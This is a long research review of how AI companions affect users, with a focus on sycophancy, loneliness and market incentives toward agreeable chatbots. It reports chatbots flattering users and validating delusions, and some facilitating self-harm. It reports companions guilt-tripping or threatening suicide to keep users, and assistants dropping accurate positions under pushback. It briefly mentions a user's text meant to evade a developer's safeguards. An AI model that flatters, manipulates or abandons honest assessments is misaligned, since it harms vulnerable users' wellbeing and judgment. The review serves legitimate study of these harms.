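*Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month. When people had to pick one main reason for using chatbots, only 11.8% chose companionship over entertainment, productivity or curiosity. But when they described their relationship with their favourite chatbot in their own words, 51% used terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of the respondents, 237 also donated chat logs, totalling 4,664 sessions and 464,687 messages. Among donors who mainly wanted entertainment, about 80% of conversations included some emotional support.

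The 51% may be too high, because someone acting out a story with a fictional boyfriend can call him that without feeling any companionship. Still, interviews also suggest that many people do not set out to find a companion. In *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people in close relationships with general assistants such as ChatGPT, and none reported intending to start a romance with an AI. Some began by asking for help with job applications, and others by writing stories. They can't have picked the assistant because it would be an agreeable partner, though its agreeableness may be part of why they stayed.

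People who do seek out a companion often have other reasons. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. They had turned to the AI because they were lonely, had fallen out with their families, were dreading exams or wanted to try out a fantasy. One had seen a YouTuber chatting with a simulated President of the United States. In the Character.AI survey, people with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to name companionship as their main reason. But social circle size, age, gender, relationship status and length of use together explained only about 3% of the variation.

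People who mainly wanted companionship reported lower well-being than other users who were equally involved with their chatbots. The estimated gap (0.48, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70) was about as large as the one between single people and people with partners. It was wider among those who used chatbots more intensively or confided in them more, but neither pattern was statistically significant when Zhang and colleagues identified companionship users from the users' own descriptions.

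These data are correlational, so they cannot show that companions make people unhappy. Unhappy people may be more likely to seek companions and may have more distress to confide. Three of the six questions about well-being also concerned loneliness, social support and belonging, so someone with few friends would score low even without using the app. The gap was 0.22 in an analysis that accounted for people's social circles but not for how intensively they used chatbots. The researchers did not measure how often the chatbots agreed with users, so the study provides no evidence on whether agreement is related to well-being.

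### What people value in a companion

Eom and Renner (2026), in *Interpersonalized Affordances*, interviewed 20 people from Reddit forums about AI companions. The interviewees had used companions for four months to five years and described four main rewards: relief from distress, speaking without being judged, feeling heard, and having their identity affirmed. Of these, only having their identity affirmed clearly involves agreement.

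The other rewards depend heavily on the companion being available and patient. One participant described waking at night, unsure whether they were having an asthma attack or an anxiety attack, when it was too late to ring a friend. Another needed to go over the same worry repeatedly and did not want to burden anyone with it. A third said they held back less than with a therapist and could talk for hours, which made the AI "a more accurate mirror". That sounds more like a wish for self-verification than for praise.

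Chen and Hiniker's participants spoke more openly about enjoying validation. One woman said that constant compliments had raised her confidence. A man described his companion's encouragement as "a deeper sense of unconditional love", and another preferred AI relationships to human ones because AI is "always positive". A student had to shut her phone in a drawer to stop herself texting her companion when she should have been studying. She came close to saying that she went back for the praise, but she mentioned availability first: "she was always there, and she always had something good to say".

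Some of those who welcomed praise seem to have had a low opinion of themselves. One man said his companion had helped him believe he deserved love. The student's companion kept telling her that she was funnier and cleverer than she thought, and she believed this had helped her make friends at college. According to self-verification theory, such people should find this praise hard to accept. The interviews are weak evidence against the theory, since nobody measured how participants saw themselves beforehand, and people who found a companion's compliments hollow would have been less likely to fall in love with it. But they show that some people who seem to doubt themselves come to value praise that contradicts those doubts, at least when it comes with months of attention.

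Participants also distinguished being understood from being agreed with or obeyed. One woman, angry with her companion, told it she was going to bed. It replied "Goodnight", which made her angrier because it took her at her word and didn't notice she was upset. A man whose former therapist kept giving him advice preferred companions that would just listen and say "I get you", a response similar to the acknowledging reply to the woman with the price list.

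Seven of the 16 had broken up with their companion, and five of those had gone back. Users drifted away mainly because the companion had lost its memory of the relationship, because the exams or heartbreak had passed, or because the companion could not share a meal or a film. Several returned because they were lonely. Chen and Hiniker did not identify too much or too little agreement among the main reasons for leaving.

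### Companions that disagree

Users can ask for agreement directly by changing a companion's instructions. Zhang and Li (2025), in *The Real Her?*, interviewed 14 young women in China. One gave her AI "a more gentle and understanding personality", especially for help with her studies. She was not necessarily asking for agreement, since a gentle tutor can still correct mistakes. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants announced what each conversation would be about, and the companion went along. Another said that creating his companion had made him wish a human partner would be "a little more obedient".

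Many users, however, do not want a companion that simply repeats their views. Lee and colleagues also surveyed 43 people and analysed 41,867 posts and comments from a Reddit forum for people with AI partners. Some participants wrote detailed instructions for their companion, while others preferred to discover its character gradually and let it choose its own name. Both groups insisted that it was not a copy of themselves. Several took disagreement as a sign that the companion had a mind of its own, and three described being "called out" by it as a milestone in the relationship. Others found a companion more authentic when it was annoyed at them for doubting that it could think for itself.

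These accounts seem to conflict with the experiments, in which most people preferred a chatbot that took their side. This may be because participants in the experiments met the challenging chatbot only once, whereas Lee and colleagues' interviewees had been with their companions for an average of ten months. People may find it easier to accept criticism from a companion that has already shown them affection, as they may with a spouse. Occasional disagreement may also make the affection more convincing, because it gives the user some reason to think that the companion's praise is not automatic. People could therefore want some disagreement and still want a companion that takes their side nearly all the time.

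Users risk little when a companion disagrees with them, because they can ask for another reply or rewrite the companion's instructions. Lee and colleagues also did not measure how often companions disagreed or about what. The subject matters because being told off for staying up late is easier to enjoy than being told that you treated your sister badly.

The participants' reactions to a new model suggest that agreement is only part of the attraction. OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o with GPT-5 set off protests, and two interviewees said they missed the older model's humour and spontaneity. One survey respondent was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic".

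Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Amplifier Effect*, interviewed 30 people from a Chinese-language community who were in romantic relationships with AI. They concluded that a companion intensifies whatever emotional state the user is already in, good or bad, because it offers so little resistance, and they suggested that designers build in some friction. The experiment with anxious and calm chatbots offers some support for this conclusion, since people wrote more negative messages to the anxious one. But interviews alone cannot show that a companion intensified someone's mood, because moods can also intensify on their own.

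### Pressing for agreement

Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, whereas transcripts can show how they react when an AI doesn't agree with them. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude, the company's general assistant, what they should do in their own lives. A classifier based on Claude checked whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

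The classifier flagged sycophancy in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations because people asked about them much more often. Claude sometimes agreed that a partner or friend was in the wrong after hearing only the user's side. It also helped people find signs of romantic interest in ordinary friendliness because they asked.

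Some users pressed for a more favourable answer by criticising Claude's first assessment or adding a lot of one-sided detail. People pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other topics. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without.

But pushback explains very little of the high rate of sycophancy in conversations about relationships. If pushback has the same effect on every topic, an extra six percentage points of it would raise the rate of sycophancy by only about half a point, while the rate for relationships is 16 points above the overall rate. Most of that gap must have another cause, perhaps that Claude hears from only one of the people involved. Some of the link between pushback and sycophancy also comes from the measure, which counts cases where Claude abandons its position under pressure,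 and these can occur only when a user pushes back.

Pushing back also doesn't always mean asking for flattery, since a user may be correcting a misunderstanding. In about four-fifths of the conversations about relationships, users didn't push back. In one conversation, a user asked whether their text messages were anxious and clingy, and an older version of Claude changed its answer when the user objected. A newer version replied that the messages were not clingy, but pointed out that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation. That answer accepts part of the user's worry and disputes the rest, which a count of agreements and disagreements would not capture.

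Anthropic used these patterns of pushback to write training examples. In a deliberately difficult test, the next model, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as its predecessor. The company acknowledges that other changes between the models may have contributed, and that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind or whom people would have asked instead of Claude.

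### People who notice the flattery

Many users recognise sycophancy and take steps against it. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, searched a large Reddit forum about ChatGPT for words related to flattery and agreement. They collected 3,600 posts from the second half of 2025, along with about 140,000 comments. Users described testing chatbots by presenting ideas they knew to be bad, pretending to be someone else, putting the same question to another system, or rewording a question to see whether the answer changed.

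One user, who relied on ChatGPT while building a startup, found that it supported even deliberately weak business ideas. This person told ChatGPT to challenge faulty reasoning. They also tried Grok, a rival chatbot, and were pleased when it called an offensive joke rude. Other users phrased questions neutrally so that the wording would not reveal the answer they hoped for. Some learned to skip the compliments, and a few stopped talking to AI about personal matters.

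Some users resented flattery mainly because it wasted their time, but others thought it had harmed them. One had been convinced that a project would succeed, then realised how readily ChatGPT praised everything, lost all motivation and gave the project up. A person with health anxiety complained that ChatGPT fed the anxiety by supplying illness statistics on request. In that case, the sycophancy was complying with a request rather than praising the user.

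Other users said they had benefited from the same warmth, including people dealing with trauma, low self-esteem or isolation. Some said it had helped them recognise abuse or be less harsh on themselves. A user who worked in mental health argued that GPT-4o was helpful because it did more than call people wonderful. For example, it might tell someone that asking for help had taken courage. This fits Kille and colleagues' finding about compliments on particular actions. Such a remark isn't sycophancy if it is true, although Noshin and colleagues include such replies when they discuss the benefits of sycophancy.

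Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 10% expressed positive feelings about it or related behaviour. These figures do not show that users are evenly divided, because the researchers counted words associated with each theme, a method that handles sarcasm and context badly, and because people who post about flattery probably have stronger views on it than those who don't.

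### When validation accompanies delusions

The most extreme evidence comes from people who seem to have been harmed by conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 391,562 messages from 19 users, many of them found through a support group. All the logs showed signs of delusional thinking, such as a belief that the user had discovered faster-than-light travel or that the chatbot was conscious. The researchers labelled the messages with a language model and checked a sample by hand.

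Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages in one part of their paper and more than 70% in another. Both figures include messages that summarised what the user had said, which made up 36% of the total. These figures overstate sycophancy as defined here, because a summary can just show that the chatbot has followed the conversation. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. In one, the chatbot told a user that an insight was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP".

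The difference between acknowledging a feeling and endorsing a conclusion had serious consequences in these conversations. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots acknowledged their pain about two-thirds of the time, which can be helpful. But they discouraged self-harm or referred users to outside help in only 56% of cases, and they encouraged or facilitated self-harm in about 10%.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations went on more than twice as long as they did after other messages. They also went on longer after the chatbot claimed to be sentient or told the user that their ideas were momentous. These messages may have kept users talking, but users who were already absorbed may also have prompted more of them. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to do the same within its next few messages.

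People in these logs sometimes worked hard to preserve the chatbot they had. One asked for a text that would keep the chatbot's personality intact despite the developer's safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. But they may not have been looking for validation at first. *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues, 2026), which involved some of the same researchers, draws on interviews with nine people who had been through such an episode. Participants often began with practical or creative tasks and only later came to rely on the chatbot for emotional support or for help with sweeping theories, which it strongly validated.

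Neither study included people who had used chatbots heavily without coming to harm. The studies therefore cannot show that sycophancy is more common in conversations that go wrong, or how often it contributes to delusions.

### What continued use reveals

People's stated preferences about companions often differ from their behaviour. Few Character.AI users name companionship as their main purpose, yet about half describe their chatbot as a friend or something similar. Many recent users in the Elon survey thought their chatbot agreed with them too much. If satisfaction were measured by who comes back, a person who enjoys the chatbot's compliments and a person who skips them would appear equally satisfied.

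Continued use shows that people prefer agreement only if they could have chosen a companion that was similar in other ways but agreed less. Suppose a man quarrels with his brother, tells his AI companion about it at one in the morning, and is told that his brother was unreasonable. If he returns the next night, it may be because the companion took his side, because nobody else was awake, or because his brother would never find out. Usage data would look the same in all three cases.

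Interview participants gave privacy, not burdening others, and fantasy as other reasons for using AI companions. One man in rural Brazil confided in ChatGPT because his girlfriend had told a friend his secrets, which then spread through his whole circle. He reasoned that the company behind ChatGPT would have no interest in his private life. A woman liked talking to her companion because she did not feel she had "bothered anybody". Others wanted to be with a goddess, a celebrity or a professor. Fantasy also tends to involve agreement, because a scene cannot continue for long if the other character refuses to play along.

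Companions can also make it hard for users to leave. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker describe companions that coaxed young adults to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for their love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested ending the relationship. Some also held users' attention by baiting them into arguments, so they were not always agreeable. When people stay with such a companion out of guilt or worry, we learn little about whether they like being agreed with.

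Changes to a companion's settings are more informative, because its price, privacy and availability stay the same. The users who told ChatGPT to challenge them chose less agreement, and the man who dictated his companion's side of the conversation chose more. These cases are too few to show which choice is more common. Companies could find out by counting how many users ask for more or less agreement and checking whether they keep the new setting.

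## What happens over weeks of use

To find out whether agreeable AI companions are good for people, researchers have to follow users for weeks, preferably after assigning them at random to different kinds of AI. Counting how many users ask for more agreement would show only what people want. Research on couples gives some reason to expect a benefit. People who feel understood by those close to them tend to have better relationships and to be more open to other views, and people who choose a sycophantic AI say that it understands them best. If feeling understood by an AI does the same good, agreeable companions should leave their users better off.

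### Support that people expect from friends

In their first study, Ibrahim and colleagues found that people want understanding and recognition mainly from those close to them, but want practical information from AI as much as from people. In the second, 391 people discussed a personal problem with either a sycophantic or a neutral AI and then rated its support. The sycophantic AI scored higher for understanding and care (d = 0.54), for recognising people's strengths (d = 0.73) and for making them sure of what to do next (d = 0.39), but no higher for practical advice. It therefore provided more of the support that people in the first study wanted mainly from those close to them.

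In the third study, 592 people named someone they would normally ask for advice, such as a friend or partner. They discussed their problem with one of the two AIs, then predicted how talking to that person about it would go. People who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need slightly more effort to make the other person understand (d = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough (d = 0.26). Both effects were a little larger when the person they named was a friend or relative.

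The researchers did not check whether these conversations took place or how they went. Feeling that one has talked enough can also be a good sign. A woman who has worked out what to do about her job may not need to call her sister, and she loses something only if her sister would have told her something the AI did not.

### Three weeks with a sycophantic AI

The fourth study followed 1,364 American adults for three weeks. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned them to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations of at least seven turns each, and the AI kept no memory between conversations. The table compares people who had the sycophantic AI with people who had the neutral one.

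| Outcome | Difference (d) | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the AI as advisers | 0.19 smaller | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | 0.03 lower | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | 0.08 lower | No |
| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
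| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No (p = .08) |

The first result amounts to 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. By the end of the three weeks, people were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic AI as to friends and family. This shift appeared early and persisted, so it looks more like a lasting first impression than a dependence that built up gradually.

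People who used the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with social interactions at 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. A randomly chosen person from the sycophantic group would be less satisfied than one from the neutral group about 56% of the time. Ibrahim and colleagues think people were comparing their friends with the AI. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the gap was 0.13 points, and a statistical analysis linked this narrower gap to 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

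There are reasons to be cautious about this explanation. If friends had come to seem like worse listeners by comparison, people should have felt less understood by them, but the trial found no reliable drop. The researchers had also registered social satisfaction as an exploratory measure, without predicting the result. The group without AI was never asked about social satisfaction, because it completed only the first and last surveys and those questions came in the surveys between them. The trial therefore cannot show whether the sycophantic AI lowered people's satisfaction or the neutral AI raised it.

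People who talked to the sycophantic AI felt better afterward than people who talked to the neutral or challenging one, and their sense that it understood them grew over the three weeks. But their general mood was no better than that of the other groups. They also did not become more open-minded, though Reis's work on responsive partners might suggest they would. Three weeks of affirmation did not make them measurably more arrogant either, although the single-session effects on apology and certainty gave some reason to fear it would. But with about 340 people in each group, the trial would miss an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation more than half the time.

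Some of the harm may fall on people the trial did not survey. The sycophantic AI's advice focused more on the user and was less considerate of others than the other versions' advice, and people said they were more likely to act on it. If a man follows such advice and stops speaking to his brother, his brother may be worse off even if the man's own mood and humility don't change.

### When liking fades

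In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied how much an AI behaved like someone who wants a relationship, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues varied how much it agreed with people. A relationship-seeking AI jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, confides in the user and shows a personal interest in them. It can do all this without agreeing with anything the user says, so this trial tests a companion's manner more than its sycophancy.

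A language model represents text internally as lists of numbers. Kirk and colleagues found a direction in those numbers, called a steering vector, that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour. They added or subtracted set amounts of this vector while the model wrote, which gave them five versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 model, from very cold (−1) to very warm (+1). Unlike a written instruction, this setting is hard for a user to override during a conversation. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions and had them talk to the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

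People found the relationship-seeking versions more engaging and likeable than the cold ones, but no more helpful. On a 100-point scale, the difference in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first conversation to 4 by the twentieth, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones more. A one-conversation study would therefore have overstated the lasting difference almost threefold. People liked a moderately warm AI (+0.5) best and were put off by the warmest one. Similarly, extra sycophancy did not increase satisfaction in Naveed and Fain's experiment.

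As a measure of attachment, people rated each week how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Their ratings were 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and rose faster over the month, although most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. People who had used these versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. At the end, 44% of all participants gave up some of their own time to say goodbye to the AI.

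Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction research, which distinguishes liking something from wanting it. In 23% of participants, sadness at parting grew while liking fell, a pattern the researchers describe as a sign of dependency forming. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 23 who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a cold one. "Dependency" seems too strong a word, because the researchers sorted everyone into one of four patterns, apparently including people whose ratings barely moved, and because people can be sorry to lose a daily routine without depending on it.

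The warm versions made no detectable difference to emotional health, a combined score for depression, anxiety and well-being (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). The result for social health, which combined loneliness and social contact, was similar (0.04, interval −0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but a very small average effect over four weeks. People felt slightly happier straight after talking to a warm version, but this benefit shrank during the month.

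The topic of conversation made more difference to people's emotional health. Kirk and colleagues assigned some participants to discuss personal and emotional matters and others to discuss British policy. The personal group came to rely on the AI more but ended the month with slightly worse emotional health than the policy group (by 0.06 standard deviations). Compared with people in a separate study who had talked to the AI only once, the personal group was no worse off and the policy group was slightly better off. This suggests a missed benefit more than direct harm, though the researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies.

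People felt more understood over time in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, but in the trial by Kirk and colleagues the feeling fell by 1.7 points a week. Ibrahim and colleagues asked about it straight after each conversation. Kirk and colleagues asked weekly and combined it with feeling connected to the AI, and that sense of connection may fade sooner once the novelty has gone.

### A chatbot, a fellow student or nobody

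Neither trial compared an AI with human company. Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) made that comparison with 296 students in their first term. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the researchers assigned each student one daily task for two weeks: texting another first-year student, texting a chatbot called Sam, or writing a one-sentence journal entry. They designed Sam to be an ideal supportive friend who listened and validated feelings.

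Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted each other and by about 2% both among those who talked to a chatbot, Sam, and among those who kept a journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students were in a less negative mood after talking to it than after journaling. But students offered support in return more often to human partners than to Sam. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

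That is plausible, but the pairs had another advantage. Lila Metko, who summarised the study for the newsletter BrainPost, notes that the pairs met in person before they started texting, so a student in a new city gained an acquaintance she might see at lunch. That may have reduced loneliness as much as the messages did. The pairs were also the most likely to keep in touch after the study ended, and fewer students kept talking to Sam.

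The largest trial found that personal conversations with AI left people worse off. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness*, a paper from the research network CESifo, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of a large sample of French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the other half carried on as usual. By the end, the first group was lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed, and ate dinner alone more often. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the trial had 12,365 participants and that the first group also spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated their AI conversations as pleasant.

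The three economists had not predicted this result. Their analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), sets out two opposing possibilities. Daily conversations might help people make sense of their worries and strengthen their relationships, or they might encourage people to dwell on problems and replace time with others. They also calculated that 8,000 participants would be enough to detect an effect of 0.06 standard deviations. A trial this large can detect effects that make little difference to most people's lives.

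The trial provides little evidence about agreement in particular, because participants chose their own AI and the researchers never saw the conversations. Fréget told Osmonbekov that a chatbot may reinforce grievances or prolong rumination, but thinking about one's problems every day might have the same effect without any AI. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would have tested this. Participants were also instructed to find something personal to discuss each evening, and people who turn to a companion only when they need one might fare better.

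Longer studies are observational. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa* followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for a year. When people began to use chatbots more for company, they later felt more emotionally isolated, as measured by a single question. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection. Loneliness may be both a reason for using a companion and a result of it, and the correlations in the Character.AI data have the same ambiguity.

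### What the AI replaces

Whether an agreeable AI harms someone also depends on what they would have done without it. Tappin, in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial*, raises this objection to the work of Cheng and colleagues, who compared agreeable AI with columnists, strangers on Reddit and an AI that condemned the user. Most people who have quarrelled with a sister would instead ring a friend, who may well take their side. Tappin suggests that friends could even be more sycophantic than a sycophantic AI.

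The possibility that friends would be just as agreeable is a strong objection to the claim that agreeable AI makes people worse off than they would otherwise be. Couples research makes it more plausible, since people tend to see their partners more favourably than the partners see themselves. But nobody has established how often friends take a person's side in the kinds of quarrel people describe to chatbots. A friend may also have met the sister someone is angry with, or remember that the same thing happened last year, and can bring this up once the anger has passed.

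Tappin accepts that no comparison is correct for every purpose. A company deciding how agreeable to make its companion needs to know how a sycophantic version compares with a neutral one, because the user will be talking to one or the other. Ibrahim and colleagues made the right comparison for that decision, but their trial provides much less evidence about whether people would be better off without a companion.

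The French trial comes closer to answering that second question because its comparison group went on with ordinary life, including any time they spent with friends, television or AI. Its result applies to people who start having personal conversations with AI because someone asks them to. For people who already use AI, researchers can take it away and see what they do instead.

Zhao and colleagues paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants, and blocked more than 30 such assistants, for two weeks in one group and a single day in the other. The two-week group became slightly less lonely (by 0.10 standard deviations) and saw more people in person (by 0.18). Their mood and general well-being did not change. Two weeks after the trial, among the 442 people who answered another survey, the two-week group was still less lonely (by 0.16).

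Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for work and other practical tasks, so they were not giving up a companion. Only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. In written answers, some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have got from AI. An AI can therefore replace human contact without flattering anyone, by answering questions that people used to ask each other. This may also explain part of the French result.

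To isolate the effect of agreement, researchers could combine these designs by recruiting people who already confide in an AI and randomly assigning them to keep it as it is, switch to a less agreeable version or give it up. Tappin also recommends diaries of how people spend their time, which would show whether a late-night conversation with an AI had replaced a phone call, an hour of videos or sleep. He adds that what AI replaces may change as more people use it, because friends they would have called may be busy talking to a chatbot.

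### The case for benefit

Comfort is the best-supported benefit, since the trials of sycophantic AI, relationship-seeking AI and Sam all found short-term improvements in mood. Feeling better for an evening has some value for a person who is lonely or upset, even if it makes no difference a month later.

Talking to an AI companion may also relieve loneliness for a time. Tappin describes a series of experiments from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026). In one, 15 minutes with a chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as 15 minutes with an anonymous stranger online, while watching YouTube or sitting alone with one's thoughts did not. In another, people who talked to a chatbot every day for a week were less lonely on most days than people who did not. These results are compatible with the UBC study, because an AI can make someone less lonely for an evening without making them less lonely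 in general.

Dropout may account for some of the reported benefit. In one experiment in the preprint *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), 23% of the chatbot group left before the end, compared with 14% of the comparison group. The researchers checked their result by matching participants on characteristics such as age and sex, but this would not correct the result if people who disliked the chatbot were more likely to leave.

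An AI might also let people practise confiding. Someone who has never told anyone about his debts may find it easier to tell his brother once he has told a companion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed personal matters became more comfortable sharing private information with the AI than those who discussed policy, and the difference grew from about 4 points to 9 over four weeks. Evidence that this comfort carries over to confiding in people is mostly anecdotal. One student, for example, believed that her companion's encouragement had helped her make friends. The people in Ibrahim and colleagues' third study felt they had already talked enough, so they might have confided in others less.

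Keeping a journal may offer some of the same benefits as talking to an AI companion. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions*, 52 people at a university in Singapore spent five days talking to ChatGPT as a friend and five days keeping a journal, in random order. Their self-esteem was higher after journaling than after the conversations. The researchers did not measure self-esteem at the start, so journaling may have raised it or the conversations may have lowered it.

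The argument for companions is strongest for people with little other support. Dunn points out that students have many chances to meet people and that a companion could be worth more to someone isolated, such as an elderly person living alone. Osmonbekov mentions a pilot programme in New York in which nearly 1,000 older adults used a chatbot and reported less loneliness, though people who join during a lonely period may improve anyway. Tappin describes a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that experts built to treat mental health problems. Over four weeks, it reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with a waiting list. Waiting can make people feel worse, which would exaggerate the benefit, but some patients would otherwise have to wait for treatment.

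Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that people with weaker social networks responded differently to the sycophantic AI on the main outcomes. But they chose participants to resemble the American population in age, sex and ethnicity, and the sample probably included few people with nobody to talk to. Such people have no friends for a companion to replace, so even a small comfort could be a gain for them.

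## Whether the market favours validating companions

A companion that does its users slightly more harm than good can still spread if they keep coming back to it. For this reason, some people fear that competition will make AI companions more and more agreeable. The argument resembles natural selection and has three steps:

1. People try different companions. The companions must differ in how much they agree, and people must use more than one or hear what the others are like.
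2. People keep the companion they like. Agreement must affect whether they stay, over and above price, memory and habit.
3. Companies copy whatever keeps users. They must be able to tell that agreement was the reason, and keeping those users must pay.

Experiments support the second step only indirectly. Just over half of the participants who tried three versions of an AI wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, and participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were more eager to return to an approving AI than to a disapproving one. Both results concern what people intended after a short conversation, not whether they were still using the AI six months later.

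### How a small difference adds up

An example with invented numbers shows why a weak preference might matter. Suppose two companions start with the same number of users, and the more agreeable one keeps 95% of its users each week while the other keeps 93%. If nobody joins or switches, after 26 weeks they have about 26% and 15% of their original users, which gives the agreeable companion about 63% of the remaining users. After a year, its share is 75%.

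Researchers could easily miss a difference of this size, because they would need about 2,200 people using each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it in a single week. A company with millions of users could detect it without trouble.

The example also overstates how much market share a product can gain through retention alone. The agreeable companion's share levels off at about 58% if both companions gain the same number of new users every week, or if everyone who leaves one moves to the other. A rival that keeps fewer users shrinks but does not disappear, so the whole market becomes agreeable only if companies copy the leader.

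The two-point gap in retention might not last, either. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the relationship-seeking AI's lead in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4 within a month. If the retention gap narrowed by the same proportion after the first four weeks, the agreeable companion would have about 56% of the remaining users after 26 weeks, rather than 63%.

### One companion for everyone, or several

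The number of options matters as much as the strength of the preference. Suppose 55% of people want an agreeable companion and 45% want a frank one. A company that offers only one companion, with one style, will please more people by making it agreeable, and then everyone gets the agreeable version, including the 45% who wanted a frank one.

Adding a second company does not necessarily give users a frank companion. If both companies offer agreeable companions, each gets half the users. A company that switched to a frank companion would have only the 45% who want one, so neither switches. With three agreeable companies, each has only a third of the users, so one of them can gain users by switching to a frank companion.

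*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) analyses a more general version of this problem, in which platforms choose from a shared pool of AI models and users go to the platform that suits them best. It proves that all platforms can settle on the same model if one type of user forms a large enough majority. Two-thirds is enough when the other users' preferences are no stronger than the majority's. The paper also gives an example in which adding a third model slightly lowers users' average satisfaction, because both platforms switch to it.

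Each platform in the analysis offers only one model. A company that lets users choose a style can serve both the majority and the minority, and it has a reason to do so even without a rival. But many users never change their settings, so the default still determines what they get.

### What the economics of news suggests

Economists have studied a similar problem in newspapers, which can also please their customers by telling them what they already believe. Mullainathan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Market for News*, assume that readers enjoy reports that fit their beliefs but dislike blatant distortion. The report that such a reader likes best is a compromise:

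report = (*k*·*b* + *c*·*d*) / (*k* + *c*)

Here *b* is what the reader believes, *d* is what the evidence supports, *k* is how much the reader wants confirmation, and *c* is how much the reader dislikes distortion.

Suppose the woman who sent out the wrong price list rates her work 3 out of 10, while the evidence supports a 7. If *k* and *c* are equal, the reply she likes best rates her work 5. If companies compete to satisfy her wish for confirmation, she therefore gets a companion that is too harsh. If she instead wants praise whatever she believes, a 10 replaces her 3 in the calculation, and the reply she likes best rates her work 8.5. Competition could produce either companion, depending on which motive is stronger.

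Mullainathan and Shleifer find that when all readers share a belief, two competing newspapers slant their reports exactly as much as a monopolist would. Competition lowers the price but doesn't make the news more accurate. When readers disagree, the two rivals slant their reports differently and can end up catering to views 1.5 times as extreme as those of their most extreme readers. This difference lets each charge more without losing readers to the other. A single owner of two newspapers would match them to readers' tastes but have no reason to go further.

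By analogy, a company that offers several styles of companion has less reason to make them extreme than rival companies do. However, newspapers in the model exaggerate to avoid competing on price, and many people use chatbots for free. Companies that compete only for users have a reason to stay near the middle.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) shows that slant can arise even if readers want only the truth. Readers often can't check a report, so they judge its source partly by whether the report fits what they already think. For example, suppose a woman is 80% sure that her sister started their quarrel. She thinks an adviser is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 60% of the time). If the adviser agrees with her, she should raise her estimate of the chance that the adviser is excellent from 50% to 59%. If the adviser disagrees, she should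 lower it to 31%.

A company that wants its companion to seem wise therefore has a reason to make it agree with users, even those who care only about good advice. This may help explain why participants in several experiments called sycophantic chatbots objective or unbiased.

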